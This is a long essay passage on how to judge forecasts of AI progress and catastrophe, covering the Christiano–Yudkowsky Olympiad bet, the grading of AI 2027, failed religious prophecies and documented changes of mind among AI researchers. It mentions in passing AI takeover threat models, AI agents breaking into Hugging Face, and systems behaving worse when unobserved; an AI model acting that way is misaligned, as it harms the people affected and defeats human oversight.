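Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are much easier to score. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a smoother transition to powerful AI, looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%, while Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

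A forecast of "at least 16%" is hard to score because 17% and 90% both fit it. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky name a higher figure so that he could claim more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

The wording later caused trouble because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a clarification on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, Christiano said he preferred his own version because it was more precise.

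In July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). It had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Commenters under Christiano's post at first disagreed about whether this met the terms. One later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

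The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast like this. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A reader of Christiano's post had put the chance of gold at 30%, so there are three forecasts to compare:

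| Forecast | Score, given that AI reached gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.92² = 0.846 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.84² = 0.706 | 0.16² = 0.026 |
| Reader, 30% | 0.70² = 0.490 | 0.30² = 0.090 |

Scoring forecasts by squared error rewards honest reporting. If you believe the chance is p and report q, your expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Someone who believes 16% expects to score 0.134 by reporting 16%, and 0.141 by reporting 8% to look cautious.

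Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano, but both scored worse than a 50% forecast would have, because both thought gold unlikely. One event cannot show whose probabilities were right. If Yudkowsky's 16% was the correct figure given what anyone knew in 2022, it would still look wrong about one time in six. Judging a forecaster by Brier score takes dozens of forecasts.

The likelihood ratio is a better measure of how much this one result should count. Yudkowsky gave it a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio is 2. Somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. Christiano had worked this out in advance and called it one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 92 divided by 84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano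 then softened the two-to-one figure because neither of them had thought very hard about the question.

He also wrote down beforehand what he would conclude if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he thought the result would reveal little about "deep facts about intelligence", since it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't claim it would show whether AI would be safe. A commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a forecast above 16%, which would mean high forecasts weren't limited to people who expected a catastrophe.

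### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might progress until it automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated how fast events had moved on each numerical prediction, as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The overall pace was about 65%, and the group judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on track.

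| Subject | What the scenario had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Rising through 2025 | Behind |
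| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, with doubt about the largest training run |

The scenario's forecast of the research speed-up did badly because its starting figure was too high. The AI Futures Project explains that it made its estimate for early 2025 before the research group METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered that estimate, and their figure for late 2025 ended up about where they had originally put early 2025.

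Some of the qualitative predictions were easy. The scenario predicted that AI companies would train their models to follow a written specification, which the graders admit was already true when the scenario came out. Other predictions were riskier. The scenario described AI agents that worked on their own for long stretches but often bungled their tasks, and the graders found this broadly accurate. It also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. The MechaHitler episode may contradict that, but the graders were unsure how to count it because users had encouraged only some of the behaviour.

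The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative one, which makes the self-grading a less serious objection. Their choice of method still affected the result. Averaging the 15 predictions one by one gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, and this gave a less favorable figure of about 65%.

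The choice of baseline was harder for METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time the task takes a skilled human. AI progress was at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the central path in the forecasters' own model, but at 66% when measured against the graph they had originally shown the public, which contained an error. A reader who wants to hold forecasters to what they told the public should use the graph.

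The AI Futures Project graded its predictions again in August 2026, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the change from the earlier grade may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the gain on SWE-bench had been only about a fifth of what was predicted. The update also records new misses. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would secure itself against professional criminals. The graders thought neither had happened.

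The forecasters said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise. In the comments on the update, one of them suggested that they might have left this measure out, since public attention does not affect the speed of AI progress. A reader objected that the public had barely noticed the Hugging Face incident either, and said he trusted the survey over the forecasters' sense that people were paying more attention. The forecaster agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more. It is reasonable to drop a measure because it has nothing to do with the speed of AI progress, but forecasters should decide that before the results come in.

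Comparing the AI Futures Project's forecasts with other people's would help show whether it saw anything that others had missed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of such forecasts, but the AI Futures Project co-wrote the analysis, so it isn't independent either. The respondents expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score and too little revenue.

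Another weakness of measuring pace is that it assumes events are following the scenario's route. The AI Futures Project checks whether things are "veering off in a different direction entirely" before it calculates a speed, but this requires judgement, and a forecaster who wants to can explain away almost any miss as a delay. The scenario also doesn't assign a probability to each event, so its predictions can't be given a Brier score.

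### From capability to catastrophe

Nearly all the predictions settled so far concern what AI can do, how much money it makes or who is building it. The frightening predictions, that AI will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone, remain open. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the graders could check benchmark scores to a decimal place, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is safe until something goes badly wrong.

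Success with the first kind of prediction supports the second, up to a limit. To use invented figures, a reader might start with three possibilities and think that rapid progress has an 80% chance of appearing if powerful AI is coming soon and a 20% chance if it isn't.

| Possibility | Before | After seeing rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI soon, and it is catastrophic | 10% | 18% |
| Powerful AI soon, and it is safe | 30% | 55% |
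| No powerful AI soon | 60% | 27% |

The reader's probability of catastrophe has almost doubled, which is a good reason to take the warning more seriously. But the safe future is still three times as likely as the catastrophic one, as it was before. Even if progress were fast enough to rule out the bottom row, the probability of catastrophe would rise only to 25%. Raising it further would require evidence that favors the catastrophic future over the safe one.

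A good record on capability might supply a little of that evidence if the same reasoning had produced both forecasts. If Yudkowsky had derived his Olympiad figure from his theory about how training shapes an AI's goals, the gold medal would have counted for the theory. Nothing in the public exchange suggests he did. He said he would have to think more and look at the available measurements before saying how far above 16% to go.

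Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a testable disagreement closer to the catastrophe itself, in events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not. Christiano reported that they could find no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". In the comments, Yudkowsky named some candidates, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, which he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on it, but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win before about 2045 unless the world was ending.

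A doubling of the economy would be evidence for Christiano's view. Other tests could come sooner, such as whether safety training that works on one generation of AI keeps working on the next, or whether systems behave worse when they think nobody is watching. Forecasters on both sides could put probabilities on these now. The AI Futures Project's capability forecasts rate "met" on this marker, with some allowance for the project having graded them itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence rates "cannot be tested" for now. Their claims about weaker systems rate "partly met", because the two men point to cases that fit but made few predictions that their critics would have disputed.

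## Judging dates and deadlines

Dates made it possible to score the Olympiad forecasts, but people also associate naming a date with false prophets. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, read the 2,300 days in a verse of the Book of Daniel as years, counted them from 457 BC and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers, the Millerites, later corrected the count, because there is no year 0 between 1 BC and AD 1, and settled on 22 October 1844. Christ did not return on that date either.

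Harold Camping had also promoted an earlier date before he announced the Rapture for May 2011. Augenblick and colleagues note that his 1992 book, *1994?*, presented 6 September 1994 only as a possible date. His network, Family Radio, later said the book was incomplete because "important subsequent biblical information was not yet known". Camping was certain about the 2011 date, and the network spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing it, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

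An exact date is a reasonable ground for suspicion, because evidence about a disaster seldom points to a particular day. Geologists who know a fault well can estimate the chance of a large earthquake over the next few decades, so someone who predicts one for next Tuesday is probably relying on something other than geology. An exact date is justified when it follows from the mechanism of the disaster. Astronomers can calculate the day on which an asteroid will strike, and the engineers who repaired old software in the 1990s knew that many of the faults would appear on 1 January 2000.

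### Refusing to name a day

The Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of the Millerite movement, believe that Christ's return is imminent. They set no date for it because they accept the verse in Matthew that no man knows the day. A test based only on whether a group sets dates would therefore flag Camping but not the Adventists.

But the Adventists pass because nobody can test their claim. They have called the Second Coming "imminent" for more than a century and a half, and no passing year could have proved them wrong. Camping's claim could be tested, and by 22 May 2011 everybody could see it was false. Someone can therefore score well for avoiding dates by making a warning too vague to score well for testability. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor describes the same pattern among careful writers on technological doom, who speak only of scenarios worth considering and so "are never publicly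 proven wrong".

Naming a date can deserve credit. The AI company Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts the chance of that at around 6% but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. The essay also tightens the definition of powerful AI so that events can prove the prediction wrong.

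### A better rule

A reader can ask what form a warning's timing takes, where that timing came from and why it has changed, rather than whether the warning has a date.

Suppose Dana thinks a dam may fail. She gives it an 8% chance of failing in each of the next ten years and a 20% chance of failing later or never. Emil gives it a 1% chance in each of those ten years. If the dam is still standing after five years, Dana had given that outcome a 60% chance and Emil 95%, so the odds shift towards Emil's forecast by a factor of about 1.6. After ten years the factor is 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). Forecasts like these can be tested gradually as the years pass, while a prediction for a fixed day is refuted once that day passes without the event, and a prediction of "soon" is never refuted.

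Dana's forecast also shows that a receding date need not be an evasion. Her median, the point by which she thinks failure is as likely as not, starts at six and a quarter years from now. After five years without a failure, 60% of her original probability remains, and half of that covers the next three and three-quarter years. Her median is now two and a half years later than it was at the start, although she has not changed her mind about the dam.

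Camping got his date from a text. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project get theirs from models, and one of these is simple enough to work through by hand. It concerns the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The starting point is "uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, made these estimates in August 2026:

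- uplift is now 2;
- uplift minus 1 doubles every five months;
- uplift will be about 20 when the automated coder arrives.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Readers who disagree with the inputs can substitute their own. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and starting there gives spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which gives November 2027. Researchers can check these inputs by measuring how fast engineers work, which was never possible for dates based on how many days God had allotted.

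A forecast from a model can still depend on as much hidden judgement as a reading of scripture. Landau-Taylor thinks this has happened with AI, and that the calculations disguise a feeling among like-minded experts that the end is near. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to choose the inputs before seeing the results, but Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, had seen the simple model's output before he set his own inputs for uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date, but the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three.

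The Millerites and Camping named new dates after the old ones had failed. Camping's Family Radio gave a reason for its change, so a stated reason isn't enough to show that a change is justified. A reader can ask whether the same reason would have changed the date before the day passed, and whether such reasons ever move the date earlier.

### The year in the title

The year in the title of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is when the team thought, as of April 2025, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive, though it looks like a date for the end of the world. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their median estimates for its arrival ran from 2028 to 2032.

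A forecaster can name a most likely year for a catastrophe and still think it probably won't happen that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster puts 10% on 2026, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029 and 43% on later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the catastrophe won't happen then. The median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

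Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By the time they published, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028. They considered setting everything a year later but decided that the rewriting would take too long.

The original scenario gave the medians in a footnote. On 22 November 2025 the team clarified in the foreword that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. Newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed the end of humanity. In January 2026 the team objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had compared the old most likely year with newer medians. They admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Their objection is fair, but Kokotajlo's own median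 had still moved a long way, from 2028 to December 2030.

The team had published its forecast as a spread of probabilities from the start, so it was not setting a date in Camping's sense. But the title summarized the forecast poorly. Far more people see a title than a footnote, and the team could have predicted how they would interpret it.

### Later, then earlier

The team has published a record of its median forecasts for AGI. The April 2026 figures below come from subtracting the shift of about 18 months the forecasters reported.

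| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo said he first changed his forecast because of an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs had probably shaped his intuitions. In November 2025 he said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's reasons for changing his forecast in 2025 included errors in the team's model, evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and early results from a new model.

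Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026. A sceptic can point out that one would expect this from somebody who always feels that the end is five years off, though Dana's median also recedes when nothing happens.

Then the dates came forward. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters gave four reasons:

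- They switched to a newer version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.
- They added results for newly tested models.
- They now thought this length doubled every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), instead of every 5.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

If the trend holds steady, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months for every ten doublings remaining. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. The shorter doubling time is based largely on measurements, but the lower threshold is based on one man's impression of a product.

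In August the medians moved slightly earlier again. The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, because some members had been allowing for deliberate slowdowns and others had not. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, because a late arrival will not count against the forecasts if governments or companies slow development on purpose.

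The largest change came in November 2026. METR had conducted an investigation inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a speed-up by then had been less than 4%.

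Their forecast now centres on a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

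Others read the same evidence differently. In his AI newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50% likely, and he worries that some people are overreacting. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly than these forecasts assume.

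The direction of past errors also matters, because doomsday prophets always err by naming a date that is too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most erred in the opposite direction, predicting slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with the best records on geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only by a little. Lifland's own forecasts show a similar error. In 2020 his median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, was 2041. In July 2026 the site's crowd median for that milestone was August 2028.

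The AI Futures Project meets this marker. It gives probabilities over years, publishes the inputs, and has moved its dates both earlier and later before any of them passed. Its headlines sound more certain than its forecasts, though. The November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its text gives odds.

### Yudkowsky's refusal

According to Landau-Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky has denounced forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive, and deliberately gives no specific dates. This lets him avoid false precision about something he thinks nobody can calculate, and it means newspapers can't report that his predicted date passed without a catastrophe.

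Because he gives no date, his readers can't hold him to anything about timing. Landau-Taylor also credits him with bringing the idea that superintelligence is imminent to a wide audience, and a warning that something is coming soon, with no date, has the same problem as the Adventists'. His demand for an immediate stop to AI development depends on some real chance that the danger is near, and he could state that chance without naming a year. If he said "at least 20% within fifteen years" and nothing happened in that time, it would count a little against him. A reader should grade him "partly met", since he avoids the prophet's mistake but makes no forecast about timing that can be tested.

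### How long the public waits

Landau-Taylor claims that people give a predicted apocalypse "about twenty or thirty years to arrive", and that most then drift away even though no one has refuted the argument. He offers historical examples but no survey data, and several of the examples don't fit his claim well.

The fear of cobalt bombs lasted a decade or two after 1950. Fear that war would destroy civilisation lasted from 1918 until the Second World War, which left people feeling vindicated. Public anxiety about global warming took off in the late 1980s and, by his account, was still strong in 2021. The Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists created in 1947 to publicise the nuclear danger, is still in use.

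Some fears also faded because the danger shrank. Landau-Taylor acknowledges that wealthy countries cleaned up most industrial pollution, and that the end of the Cold War helped quiet talk of nuclear winter. In those cases people may have lost interest for good reason. To tell boredom from good judgement, pollsters would have to ask the same questions about the same dangers for decades, including some dangers that had not changed.

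If audiences lose patience with true warnings as well as false ones, most people will have stopped listening before a danger forty years away arrives. Fading public interest is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a warning.

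## Checking how forecasters respond to contrary evidence

A forecaster who moves a date, or anyone who changes their mind about a danger, may be following the evidence or rescuing a belief. A popular way to tell the difference is to assume that true believers never give up, and believe even more strongly when the world fails to end. Much of the support for that assumption comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book's account of events has not held up well.

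### The flood of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her main allies were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

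No saucer came. Early on 21 December, Martin wrote down a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers had turned away most reporters before that night, but now they rang the newspapers themselves.

The psychologists took this as evidence for the theory that believers may recruit to ease cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the painful conflict people feel when events contradict a belief they have given up a job or friends for. Recruiting can ease the conflict for believers who have one another's company, because each convert makes the belief seem more likely to be true. They applied the theory to the Millerites and hinted that it explained the first Christians.

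Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, checked the psychologists' story against their own research notes, which had been in a sealed box of Festinger's papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he shows that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. A UFO magazine ran Laughead's announcement of the prophecy in September 1954, although the psychologists wrote that nobody they knew of had published it. On 18 December Riecken noted that newspaper coverage had "led to a great deal of proselytizing". The psychologists also described similar visits in opposite ways. In early December the group taught a visiting cemetery-plot salesman for more than an hour, which the psychologists treated as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, the group taught an airman for an hour and a half, which the psychologists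 presented as eager outreach.

The researchers also helped to produce the reaction they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically," Festinger wrote, and started writing the message about the cancelled flood.

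The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on to teach as Sister Thedra, and she does not defend the flood prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled.

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the misrepresentation was deliberate. Intent is hard to judge from old notes, but the facts about recruiting are hard to dismiss because they come from the researchers' own records. Festinger also contradicted himself in print. In 1956 he and his co-authors counted 33 people at the Michigan meetings, only eight of them heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that a group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely".

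### What still stands

Other researchers looked for the same burst of recruiting and mostly did not find it. Hardyck and Braden saw none in 1962 among Pentecostals whose predicted disaster had not come. Balch and colleagues found in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Zygmunt and Singelenberg each found that failed dates reduced recruiting by Jehovah's Witnesses.

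Scholars of religion kept a weaker version of the claim, that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly disputes this too. One influential review listed five surviving groups, but he says two of them fell apart at once, one lost most of its energy or members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), he argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are far easier to find than groups that vanished. Even among the published cases, he finds that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Groups that base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that depend on one person's revelations.

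The historian Aaron Gulyas offers the best objection to Kelly. He told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO beliefs deepened after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seems to think. Gulyas and Kelly are describing different beliefs, since Martin stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the aliens. Even the retreat from the flood prophecy was partial. Charles Laughead told the same UFO magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts that as backing down, but Laughead was also suggesting that the rescue had taken place.

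There is little reason to expect failed prophets to grow more fervent, and some reason to expect them to drop the prediction but keep the outlook that produced it. A commenter in the forum thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that anybody could see no flood had come on 21 December, whereas a scientific claim may take a great deal of research to check. People can therefore hold a mistaken view about how training shapes an AI's goals for years without any event plainly refuting it.

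### How believers rescue a prediction

J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, collected the ways groups respond when a prophecy fails in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985). He starts from three that Zygmunt had identified: a group can set a new date, blame somebody for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true in some unnoticed way. Melton thinks most groups eventually settle on the third.

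His main example is the Universal Link, a network of believers in Europe and America. Its founder reported that a Christ-like visitor would reveal himself by Christmas morning 1967 through "nuclear evolution", and members expected an event that everyone could see. When nothing happened, one leading member explained that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she was describing a great outpouring of spiritual energy. Members had replaced their original prediction with a claim that nobody could check.

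Melton also describes a follower who defended a failed prophecy with a new prediction that could be checked. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh, and several doctors agreed that she was pregnant. She died without giving birth. Her follower George Turner explained that heaven had taken the child straight from the womb, and predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When that year passed, Turner lost credibility and John Wroe gained it. Wroe taught that Shiloh would return after a period of testing of no fixed length.

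Kelly's criticism also applies to Melton's cases, because a group has to last long enough for someone to record how it explained itself. But the cases are still useful as descriptions of evasive revision.

### A procedure for judging a change of mind

A reader can examine any claimed change of mind in four steps:

1. Find a dated statement of the earlier view, in the person's own words from the time.
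2. Identify the evidence that arrived afterwards, and ask whether the earlier view made it likely or unlikely.
3. Find a later dated statement about the same question.
4. Compare the two, and see whether the conclusion moved or only the argument for it.

The first step matters because memories drift towards whatever the person believes now. Festinger's account of his own study changed within a year.

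The fourth step needs care, because a forecaster can reasonably keep a conclusion after one of the arguments for it fails. They may have other arguments, or the failed one may have mattered little. It would be odd, though, if their confidence didn't change at all after the failure of an argument they had relied on heavily.

Raising a risk estimate counts as updating just as much as lowering it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40%. Researchers are about to test whether safety training that worked on one generation of AI works on the next, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will fail. If a failure would raise her estimate to 60%, then a success has to lower it to 35%, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%. Her current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If that average were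 higher or lower, she would already expect to revise her estimate in that direction, and should do so now.

Readers can ask anyone who has become more worried what result would have made them less worried, and by how much. Someone who would have raised their estimate after a failure but left it unchanged after a success is gathering support for a view they already hold. The same test applies to an optimist who becomes calmer with each well-behaved chatbot but did not become more worried when agents broke into Hugging Face.

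### Recorded changes among AI researchers and funders

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, began to outperform other AI methods in the early 2010s, and language models followed. Several prominent people left dated statements on both sides of these events:

| Person | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | May 2012: the main organisation working on AI risk had not made a good case for funding | 2016: AI risk is a priority for his foundation, with at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
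| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Before 2023: AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away, or more | May 2023: 5 to 20 years; December 2024: a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years |
| Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer | Before 2023: human-level AI is decades away, perhaps a century | 2023: 5 to 20 years |
| Paul Christiano | February 2022: 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | October 2023: 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure for capturing a star's energy |

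Karnofsky left the fullest record of a change of view. In 2012 he published long objections to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became MIRI. Four years later he published an essay on three subjects about which he had changed his mind, including AI risk. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, but after talking to many of them, he decided that no established field had studied the question properly. He meets the marker because he stated his old view, his new view and the reason for the change.

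Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023, as he left Google, that he no longer believed his old estimate of when AI would become smarter than people. He had been impressed by what language models could do, and by the fact that many copies of a digital system can pool what each one learns, which brains cannot do. Bengio revised his own estimate after ChatGPT appeared, and admitted in 2023 that he had met the arguments about catastrophe years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough. People in his position have a motive to resist alarm as well as to spread it, because concluding that their life's work may be dangerous is uncomfortable.

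Both men had good evidence that powerful AI was closer than they had thought, which bears more on Carlsmith's timing premise than on his others. Hinton offers his 10% to 20% estimate as a rough judgement, so he has clearly documented his change of view on timing but explained much less about why the outcome would be bad.

Christiano did something rarer when he wrote, before the Olympiad bet, that a gold medal would move his estimate to perhaps 40%. But he gave that same figure, for a more demanding kind of AI, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2023, nearly two years before the medal. If he follows his note, his estimate should now be above 40%, unless he was already counting on the medal in 2023. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier, and he publishes his reasons when they move.

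Some forecasters have also become less alarmed, though the evidence for this is often harder to assess. In November 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, published an essay called *AI is easy to control*, which put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and alter every part of a network, rerun situations and train directly against bad behaviour, none of which a parent or employer can do with a person. They were arguing for a low estimate, but a reader would need an earlier dated estimate from them to count this as an update.

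Barnett, of Mechanize, is another optimist whose views do not depend on a single argument. In April 2024 he updated his running thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020), with a summary of the ideas that make him more hopeful than most people in effective altruism and less inclined to support heavy regulation. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he argues that even AI systems with goals unlike ours would probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because trade would serve them better than force. Refuting his view that alignment is fairly easy would therefore not refute his optimism. Both optimists and pessimists can reasonably hold a view for several separate reasons.

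Counting famous conversions is a poor way to weigh the evidence. Newspapers report a pioneer who becomes frightened, but seldom report the many researchers who looked at the same systems and did not change their minds. This bias resembles the one Kelly found in studies of surviving sects. One well-documented conversion is more useful than a long list of names because readers can examine the reasons for it.

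### Yudkowsky's record before 2022

The most damaging charge under this marker is that leading pessimists have swapped their arguments while their conclusion stayed put. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a version of it in 2022. He was responding to an essay that April in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's failure as almost certain. Garfinkel thought readers were giving that view weight because of who held it, since the essay contained few new arguments, so he set out some of Yudkowsky's older forecasts:

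- Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive by about 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, debating Robin Hanson, he argued that a small team might build an AI that improved itself very quickly, without needing vast computing power.

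The most important forecast here is the one Yudkowsky made about nanotechnology when he was about 20. One defence is that anyone's youthful essays look foolish later. Garfinkel replies that few 20-year-olds start an organisation to prevent the end of the world and describe themselves as uniquely placed to do it. He also finds the old prediction strikingly similar to the current one. Both expect a technology to kill everyone in a sudden and nearly unavoidable disaster, though the technology is different.

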